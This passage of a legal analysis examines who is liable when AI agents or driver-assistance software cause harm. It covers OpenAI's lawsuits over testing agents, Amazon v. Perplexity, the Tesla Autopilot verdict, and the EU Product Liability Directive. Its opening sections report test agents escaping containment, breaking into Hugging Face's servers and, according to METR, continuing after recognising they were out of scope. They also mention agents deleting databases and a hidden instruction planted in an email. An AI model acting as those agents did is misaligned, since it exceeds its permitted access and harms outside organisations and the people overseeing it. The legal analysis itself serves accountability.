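A judge can impose less than these maximum amounts. Counting incidents seems the most natural approach to a claim about unsafe testing, because each incident reflects a separate failure by people at OpenAI. Counting agents would make the penalty depend on how the software divided its work. One agent that did everything would cost OpenAI $2,500, while 700 agents doing the same damage would cost $1.75 million. But a company that chooses to run hundreds of agents at once takes a larger risk than a company that runs one.

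The misleading-statements claim could lead to much larger penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a court found that OpenAI's safety claims had reached a million Californians in separate communications, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge would probably consider that excessive, but the state may still gain more by proving that OpenAI made a false promise than by proving the hack.

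Penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would get nothing from them. The state also seeks restitution of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, along with any profits from the alleged violations. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold, so those profits would have to come from elsewhere, such as from customers who paid for ChatGPT because they believed the safety claims. That amount would be difficult to calculate.

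A binding order may therefore be the most valuable remedy. OpenAI says it has tightened isolation, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It also stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. These measures were voluntary, and voluntary measures can end quickly. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that a pause in training OpenAI's most capable models, announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October. A court could make some safeguards compulsory, though judges are not well placed to update a technical order as models change. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act concerns a separate power to stop an agent.

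OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state's suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the Attorney General. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped during testing and breached other organisations, so there is some truth in the claim that the problem is shared. But a whole industry can be careless, so a common problem is not a defence in itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugboats unfit for sea because they had no working weather radios, although most tugboat companies didn't supply them.

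As of early December 2026, both cases were at an early stage and neither had gone to trial. The factual claims in the complaints were still allegations, except where OpenAI had admitted them.

### Amazon and the agent that someone did send

Intent is much easier to establish when a company deliberately sends an agent somewhere. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity under both the federal Act and section 502 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon alleged that it had told Perplexity to stop, that Comet disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had got around a technical block within a day.

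Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whose permission Comet needs to use Amazon's site. Perplexity says the agent acts for the customer, who may use the account and choose help in doing so. Amazon says it owns the computers and can refuse an agent access even if the customer permits it. Nobody claims that Comet accessed the site by accident.

The leading precedent favours Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook users' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the users' consent was no longer enough. It compared the company to someone who has a friend's permission to collect jewellery from a safe deposit box but can still be turned away by the bank for arriving with a shotgun. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed similar reasoning and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the appeals court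 soon put it on hold.

The comparison is less persuasive for a shopping agent that does only what the customer could do by hand. If websites could always override the customer's consent, Amazon could exclude agents that compare its prices with a rival's and admit only its own agents. But a website that always had to accept the customer's choice couldn't exclude even a careless agent that exposes customers' accounts. A sensible rule might require agents to identify themselves and let websites exclude them for security reasons, but hacking statutes weren't written to settle questions of competition.

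Hugging Face can easily show that the agents lacked permission. It never allowed them in, and people whose credentials leak have not consented to strangers using them. A win for Amazon in *Amazon v. Perplexity* would therefore do little for a plaintiff who can't prove the defendant's knowledge. It could help indirectly, by confirming that an agent's access counts as access by the company behind it.

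### Judging the act instead of the intention

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, because programs don't have intentions in the way people do. A court could ask whether a program's conduct was reasonable, or presume that the program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the program would bear the responsibility.

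Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company shouldn't owe less care because it has replaced a person with software. To apply this to the Hugging Face break-in, suppose OpenAI had hired human hackers for an internal contest, and some had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI would probably be liable, because going too far is a foreseeable risk of employing people to hack. It could still argue that the hackers were cheating for their own benefit, but that argument makes little sense for software, which has no personal interests or money of its own. The objective approach would therefore make OpenAI at least as responsible for the agents as for the humans.

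The approach is less convincing as a basis for criminal punishment. Presuming intention means attributing to a company a state of mind that nobody in it had. That may be acceptable when the result is compensation, but a criminal conviction also condemns the defendant. In practice, a court would also have to decide whose expectations determine which consequences are foreseeable. If the test is what a human hacker would have expected, the entry into Hugging Face clearly counts as intended. If it is what OpenAI's managers expected, the court must return to the warnings in May, June and July, and the standard looks much like ordinary negligence.

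That may be good enough for civil cases. Legislators could rewrite the civil part of section 502 so that a system's owner can recover damages when a company's agent enters the system without permission and the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that the company acted "knowingly", and because the statute would cover its losses directly, the rule on pure economic loss would matter less. Security researchers would need some protection for honest mistakes, such as when an agent follows a wrong address in its instructions and leaves at once.

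### A duty to build agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) start earlier, with how companies design agents. They argue that developers should build agents to refuse illegal acts even when the acts would benefit their users, and that the law could give agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as people. They worry most about a perfectly loyal agent that will break the law for whoever controls it.

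The July agents had a different fault, since OpenAI had not asked for the crime, but a reliable habit of obeying the law would still have stopped them. A court would also find it easier to judge whether the agents had that habit than to judge a state of mind. The plaintiff would ask what OpenAI had built and how the company had tested it, and would not need to find an employee who expected the attack.

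However, OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents with fewer restrictions. Breaking into Hugging Face is illegal, though it may take the same technical steps as legally breaking into a practice target. A lab can't measure hacking ability with an agent that refuses to hack, so the agent would need to know whose computer it had reached and whether the owner had agreed. According to METR, some agents recognised that they had gone out of scope and continued anyway. If their written reasoning was accurate, they were unwilling to stop, and more legal knowledge would have made no difference.

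Any exception for testing would have to require strict containment, because a lab that turns off an agent's obedience removes a safeguard that protects everyone else. OpenAI's tests relied mostly on containment even though agents had already escaped it once. A reasonable version of the duty might let a lab choose which safeguard to remove for a test but require it to stop when the remaining one fails. Under that rule, OpenAI should not have restarted the tests on 7 July until it had shown that the agents could no longer get out.

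For agents in ordinary use, the harder problem is deciding which law to follow. Comet could obey every clear rule against theft or fraud, but courts have not finally settled whether it may enter a customer's Amazon account. A website could block an agent that stopped at every legal doubt by sending a threatening letter, but it would have very little protection from one that proceeded whenever it had a legal argument. O'Keefe and colleagues' duty works best for obviously illegal acts, such as breaking into a stranger's servers to copy the answers to a test.

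## Driver assistance and self-driving cars: liability that moves with control

Companies that let software act by itself often tell a human to supervise it, and blame the human when something goes wrong. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami accepted only part of that defence in *Benavides v. Tesla*. It held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash, even though the driver admitted he had been looking for his phone. Britain has passed laws that specify in advance who is responsible while software drives a car that needs no supervision.

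### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, meaning the car could steer and control its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to act.

McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that type of road, and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people who had got out to look at the sky. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

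According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and never braked. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert. At 62 mph, that left McGee about 150 feet, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from that speed if the driver brakes instantly.

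In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the last journey, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

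### Whose fault was it?

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to Fortune (2025). The claims that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury. These were product liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove a defect that helped cause the crash. They had suffered physical harm, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss did not bar their claims.

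The plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could use it on a two-lane country road. The block looks like the easiest of the three to build, because the car had already detected that it was off the highway when it applied the 45 mph limit.

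In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 had all three features, and that none of the advanced cars it tested could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the technology available when the product was made. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause other collisions.

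Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their own experts accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. But McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The jury could reasonably infer that a driver who has to steer for himself is less likely to search the floor at 62 mph.

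Marketing helped to explain why McGee might have expected so much. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. The US road safety regulator later found that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. McGee said Elon Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) notes that the court also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

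The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third party as the victim. That probably mattered because a jury can decide that a careless driver should bear his own loss, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot or on McGee.

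### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, for a total of $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of that, or $42.57 million. McGee's share was $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Florida generally doesn't make one defendant pay another's share.

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, thinks the award shows how strongly marketing evidence can influence a jury.

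Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded, but the parties disagree about whether that means the total compensation or only Tesla's share. Using the total of $129 million gives a cap of $387 million, which would leave the punitive award intact, while using Tesla's share gives a cap of $127.71 million, which would cut the award by more than a third. Tesla argues that the first method could produce absurd results, because a defendant 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation and up to $900,000 in punitive damages. The table shows what Tesla would pay under the main alternatives it proposed to the trial court.

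| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| No punitive damages, and total losses cut to $69m | $22.77m | $0 | $22.77m |

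Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). That refusal would save it money only if it won on punitive damages or got the verdict overturned.

### The verdict since August 2025

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those states filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower cap (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S.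 Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026).

The punitive damages seem the part of the judgment most likely to be overturned. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on a record that Tesla calls materially identical. The finding of fault seems more likely to stand, because appeals courts rarely replace a jury's view of disputed facts. Even if the whole judgment is upheld, other juries will not have to divide the blame in the same way.

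Few companies will want to test that in court. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a car that had hit a parked fire truck in 2023 while on Autopilot, so no jury will decide whether Musk's marketing was to blame (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

### How quickly can a supervisor take over?

The argument that a driver should have intervened depends on whether people can do so in time. Researchers usually test this in a simulator by letting the car drive, sounding an alert and measuring how long the driver takes to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and longer when they were holding a phone or another device.

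Drivers vary widely around the average time needed to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers at motorway speed with no emergency, so they could take over when they felt ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. Drivers can take much longer to steer steadily again than to take over the controls. In an earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds.

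McGee's car could scan for obstacles up to 525 feet ahead, which is 5.8 seconds at 62 mph. If it had sounded an alert at that distance, a driver who reacted in 2.7 seconds would have traveled about 245 feet before braking and another 150 while stopping, leaving 130 feet to spare. A driver who took six seconds to react would have hit the Tahoe before braking. The alert would therefore have given some drivers enough time to stop, but almost nobody could have stopped with only 1.65 seconds of warning.

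These studies probably overestimate how well humans supervise, because the participants knew they were in an experiment and received a prompt when they needed to act. A Level 2 driver has to notice the danger without help, often after hundreds of uneventful miles. The regulator said Autopilot's controls on drivers' attention were too weak for how much of the driving it did. The same mismatch exists when an office worker approves an agent's actions all day. McGee is an imperfect example of it, however, because he was pressing the accelerator and had not simply stopped paying attention.

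### The British alternative

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. McGee's Model S would have failed this test, so in Britain he would have been an ordinary driver, responsible for everything the car did. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, so a company could not sell a supervised system as self-driving.

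A carmaker that wants to sell a car that drives itself on motorways first applies to the government for authorisation, which specifies where and when the feature may be used. The application must name an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. It remains answerable for how the car drives after the sale, and the regulator can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted if the company hides or falsifies safety information.

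The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity does not cover other duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. If the person has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and must keep driving safely while the person prepares. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. If the user doesn't respond, the car must handle that safely, for example by stopping. For cars that never require a user, a separate licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

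The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets the rules for compensation. Suppose the car is driving itself when it hits a motorcyclist, causing injuries assessed at £80,000. The motorcyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software had a defect. The car's insurer pays. If the motorcyclist was 25% to blame for riding without lights, the insurer pays £60,000. The insurer can then try to recover that amount from whoever was legally responsible, such as the carmaker.

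The insurer still has to prove negligence or a defect in that second claim. The victim is paid before any dispute about the software, as with the first payer that some Singapore lawyers proposed for AI agents. The insurer may decide that a £60,000 claim doesn't justify expensive litigation over source code. Motorists then pay for the carmaker's mistake through their premiums. Insurers with thousands of policies on the same car model have a stronger reason to sue.

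### As safe as a careful driver

Under the 2024 Act, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall.

It is hard to prove that a car meets the standard. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles. A new system would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Regulators will have to rely on simulations, minor collisions and near misses. Each software update may make some of the old evidence less useful.

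Only part of this scheme operates so far, so nobody yet knows how well it would handle a serious crash. The insurance rules in the 2018 Act came into force in April 2021, but they applied only to cars on a government list, and that list was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Most of the 2024 Act, including authorisation and the user's immunity, depends on detailed regulations. The government has aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 it said it would bring forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

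### Would it work for office agents?

A car has a number plate, and its owner must insure it before taking it on the road. An office agent may be a few files that an employee set up in an afternoon. Its owner can change the model, instructions and tools the same day, so it is difficult to say exactly what a regulator would have authorised. If the agent exposes a stranger's records, that person may not know which company to ask for an insurance policy, if one exists.

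Cars also record what they do, though this helps less if the company controls the data. Tesla told the plaintiffs it had no such data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek reported that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said on a podcast that the data would have gone unnoticed without the forensic specialist, according to a transcript filed with Tesla's motion. PocketOS had a milder version of this problem, because its suppliers held much of the evidence about its deleted database.

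The type of loss is a less obvious obstacle. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and some property damage, but most harm from office agents is lost money or leaked information. The insurer would not have to pay for that even if Parliament replaced the word "vehicle" with "agent". If lawmakers added financial loss, payouts could be almost unlimited and an insurer would want a cap, because one faulty update could cause the same mistake at 10,000 companies overnight.

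Supporters of copying the model can reply that the road system also developed gradually. Cars had been on British roads for more than 30 years before Parliament made insurance compulsory in 1930, and new drivers did not need to pass a test until 1935. Lawmakers could start with one narrow type of agent, such as agents that make payments from business accounts. Each would need a registered owner, a named company answerable for its behaviour, a log held by someone else, and insurance that pays victims first, up to a fixed amount. Banks could refuse payments from unregistered agents, much as police stop cars without plates.

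A human comparison is also easier to find for a narrow job. Suppose a retailer's staff wrongly approve six of every 1,000 refund requests and its agent wrongly approves four. Over 100,000 requests, the staff make 600 mistakes and the agent makes 400. But if the average mistake costs £30 for staff and £90 for the agent, the staff's mistakes cost £18,000 and the agent's cost £36,000. A competent-human standard for agents would have to count the cost of errors as well as their number. This reply is persuasive for refunds and payments, but much less so for a general assistant like Alice's, which might book a restaurant one day and hack a server the next.

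The rule on handovers may be the easiest part to copy. A company could either declare that its agent works without supervision and accept liability for what it does, or declare that a human must supervise it and give that person enough warning and time to act. Companies would be tempted to call every agent "supervised" to avoid liability, so the label would need a test, such as whether people in realistic trials catch the agent's mistakes.

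Most agents also have an advantage over cars because they can simply stop. A car at 62 mph has to keep acting while it waits for a human, but Alice's assistant could have waited until she woke up. However, an agent that stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could do harm, so its builder would have to plan a safe stopping point before the work began.

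## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of fault

People in European Union member states can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, although the EU has no insurance scheme for software like Britain's for self-driving cars. The no-fault rule dates from 1985, but lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered software. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, settles the question by treating software as a product.

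Member states have to write the Directive into their own law, and with few exceptions they can't make its rules stricter or more lenient. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

Suppose Petra, who lives in Cologne, subscribes in 2027 to a new personal agent. An Irish company sells it under its own brand, and it runs on an American developer's model. Petra asks it to free up space on the family computer by removing duplicate files, and to pay the outstanding bills. The agent permanently deletes 12 years of family photos and documents. It also finds a fake invoice in Petra's email and sends the fraudster €14,000, all the money in the family's bank account.

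### Is the agent a product, and who made it?

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, say this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. But information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot only told Petra which files to delete might try a similar argument, but here the software deleted them itself.

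The start date could cause more trouble. For physical goods, EU law applies to each item separately, so a kettle that first goes on sale in 2027 is new even if the model is old. It is less clear how to date a cloud service that changes every week. A "substantial modification" creates a new product. To qualify, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a software update must change the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, and must also change the hazard or increase the risk. If an agent could only sort files in 2026, a 2027 update that let it pay bills would probably qualify, while a routine bug fix would not.

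Under Article 8, the Irish company is liable as the manufacturer. It would be liable even if another firm had built the agent and it had only added its brand. The American developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective. Petra can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it later. Since the developer is outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Hobbyists who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's flaws.

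The definition also covers very small businesses. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional who builds apps with an AI coding tool, argues that the new rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that make software. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so someone who wins a claim against a one-person company may collect nothing.

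### Which of the family's losses count

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, not companies. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

| Loss | Amount | Does the Directive cover it? |
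|---|---:|---|
| A specialist's bill for recovering the photos | €1,200 | Yes, as destroyed private data |
| Rebuilding a spreadsheet of household and freelance accounts | €600 | No, because Petra also used it for work |
| The payment to the fraudster | €14,000 | No, because it is pure economic loss |
| Overdraft charges | €80 | No, for the same reason |
| Distress over photos the specialist couldn't recover | Uncertain | Only if national law compensates it |

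Petra can recover €1,200 of her €15,880 in measurable losses, or less than 8%. She can recover that amount only if she has no free way to restore the photos, because data she could download again would not count as a material loss. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone. This makes small claims like hers more worthwhile.

The Directive protects data, such as the spreadsheet, more narrowly than other property. If the agent had ruined a laptop that Petra used for both home and work, the Directive would cover the laptop, because it excludes only property used exclusively for work. But it excludes data that has any professional use. According to the recitals, this stricter rule is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

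Petra could argue that the bank transfer "corrupted" the data in her account, but that seems unlikely to work because the bank's records accurately show a real payment. If the agent had instead deleted the only key to €14,000 of cryptocurrency, she might recover the full value, because the key is private data and Article 6 covers all material losses that result from destroying it. The family loses the same amount either way, and it's hard to see why the agent's maker should pay in one case and not the other.

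To recover the €14,000, Petra would have to rely on her contract with the Irish company, a negligence claim or her bank. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but her bank may reply that she authorised the agent or was grossly negligent in giving it her login. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October 2026 that they would bear such losses if they gave an agent their credentials, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If the agent had published the family's documents instead of deleting them, any claim would come under data protection law.

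### Proving the defect

Petra must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Because the test is about safety, an agent that books a dull hotel isn't defective in this sense, though it may be a bad product.

A court has to consider how the company presented the agent, how people could foreseeably use it, how it interacts with other products and whether it can keep learning after the sale. Foreseeable use includes some carelessness, so the company can't expect every customer to write perfect instructions. It also can't make an unsafe agent safe by listing everything that might go wrong. In the Singapore lawyers' hypothetical case, Company Y's warning about unexpected actions would therefore do little to protect it from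 liability under the directive.

Most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Under Article 9, Petra only has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her instruction, the empty folders and the agent's last message. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. The court can restrict who sees a trade secret, and it must keep the order proportionate, so Petra probably won't get the model's entire training data.

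Article 10 then provides several presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to Petra |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Useful if the agent's logs go missing |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | Less useful, since few such rules exist for personal agents |
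| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Strong, because she asked it to remove only duplicates |
| The product had a defect that typically causes this kind of damage | Causation | Useful once she has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Useful if experts can't explain the deletion |

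The last presumption deals most directly with AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. How much the presumption helps depends on each country's standard of proof. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a faulty update caused the deletion. German judges normally have to be fully convinced, so the claimant would fail to prove causation without the presumption but could succeed with it. In Ireland, claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not, so a 60% chance would be enough without the presumption.

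### Is a surprising act a defect?

A product such as a sharp knife can hurt someone without being defective. Suppose the agent tidies a million computers a year and destroys important files on 20 of them. The Irish company could argue that people accidentally delete their own files more often than that, and that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will find it difficult to interpret "defect" for complex systems that adapt.

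The recitals favour Petra. Under them, the public can legitimately expect companies to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer stays liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. But recitals only help courts interpret the articles. A court might read the recital on unexpected behaviour as barring the defence that the agent learned it after the sale, without treating all unexpected behaviour as a defect.

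English judges disagreed about a similar problem under the 1985 rules. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some blood carried the virus, but for much of the period they had no way to test for it. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public had never accepted that risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a hip implant that broke, another judge criticised this approach and gave more weight to the balance of risks and benefits. Neither decision binds courts in the EU. If an EU court followed the first, the company's low error rate would not help it much, but a court that followed the second would ask what more the company could reasonably have done.

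For Petra, both approaches probably lead to the same result, because a simple safeguard was available. The agent could have kept deleted files for 30 days, as Railway now delays the deletion of databases. A court could find the agent defective for lacking that delay without deciding whether the model's choice was a defect. The decision would be harder if the agent turned off the heating on a freezing night and the pipes burst, because that damage can't be reversed the way a delayed deletion can.

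A successful claim could also help other customers. A court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The Court of Justice developed this rule for pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* (2015), and it might fit software even better, because every copy of a version is the same. The company could reply that other customers gave the agent different instructions and tools.

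### The defence that nobody could have known

Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test uses the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. In a 1997 case about the old rules, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice said that research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria would not count as accessible, because a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find it.

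The defence requires the defect itself to have been undiscoverable, so it wouldn't be enough for the Irish company to argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion of Petra's photos. It was public knowledge well before 2027 that agents could delete the wrong files, as they had destroyed live databases at Replit's customer in 2025 and at PocketOS in 2026. The judge in the blood case rejected the defence because it doesn't cover a known risk, even when nobody can tell which bag is infected.

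A reader's letter in The Irish Times, *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026), points out that nobody can guarantee that AI systems are correct or test them fully in advance. A company that cites this as evidence that its agent's defect was undiscoverable should rarely succeed, because it knew about the limits of testing when it chose to sell the agent. The defence is more convincing for a new type of fault, such as when a model behaves well in every test anyone has devised, then starts deleting files because of a flaw that researchers discover and explain only a year later.

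A manufacturer remains in control of a product while it can supply updates, and under the recitals the state of knowledge is judged over that whole period. The period is therefore longer for software than for a product like a kettle. If researchers publish the flaw in May and the agent deletes Petra's files in July, the company can't rely on what was known when it launched the agent in January. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reading of the Directive under which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond its manufacturer's control. That reading seems hard to reconcile with the final text, which defines control partly by the ability to supply updates.

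Countries can also narrow the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 rules and may keep doing so if they notify the European Commission. Other countries may remove it for specific types of product, such as agents with access to people's computers, if they can show that this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

The company's other defences look weaker. A kettle maker can escape liability by showing that the fault probably arose after the sale, but Article 11 removes that defence when the fault comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The developer has a better argument if the Irish company's design, rather than the model, caused the defect. Under Article 13, neither company can reduce what it owes because of a third party's act, such as a fraudster's email containing a hidden instruction to delete files. But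 Petra's own fault can reduce her compensation. If a court found her 25% to blame for having no backup, she would receive €900.

Article 15 prevents the companies from capping or excluding this liability in their terms. Petra has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In most cases her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period.

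### The same accident at a business

If the agent did the same thing to a company with ten employees, the claim would fail under Article 5, because the company is not a natural person. A self-employed wedding photographer would satisfy Article 5 but fail under Article 6, because the lost photos were for work. PocketOS could not have used the Directive either. Businesses can still sue in contract or negligence, subject to liability caps and limits on claims for financial loss.

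A business that develops a product for its own use can still be a defendant, because the directive counts it as a manufacturer. If a hotel builds an agent to run its lifts and the agent injures a guest, the guest can claim compensation from the hotel without proving that anyone there was careless.

### The directive the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but given claimants help with the evidence. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a legal duty, that this breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's behaviour, and that the behaviour caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the AI's behaviour, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

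Whether Petra could have recovered her €14,000 would have depended on where she lived. French courts can compensate purely financial loss caused by someone's fault, so the presumption might have helped her there. The main negligence provision in German law protects interests such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, and the proposal would not have changed that. Its disclosure rules also covered only high-risk AI systems, which probably don't include a household assistant. Businesses might have gained more, because the proposal was not limited to natural persons.

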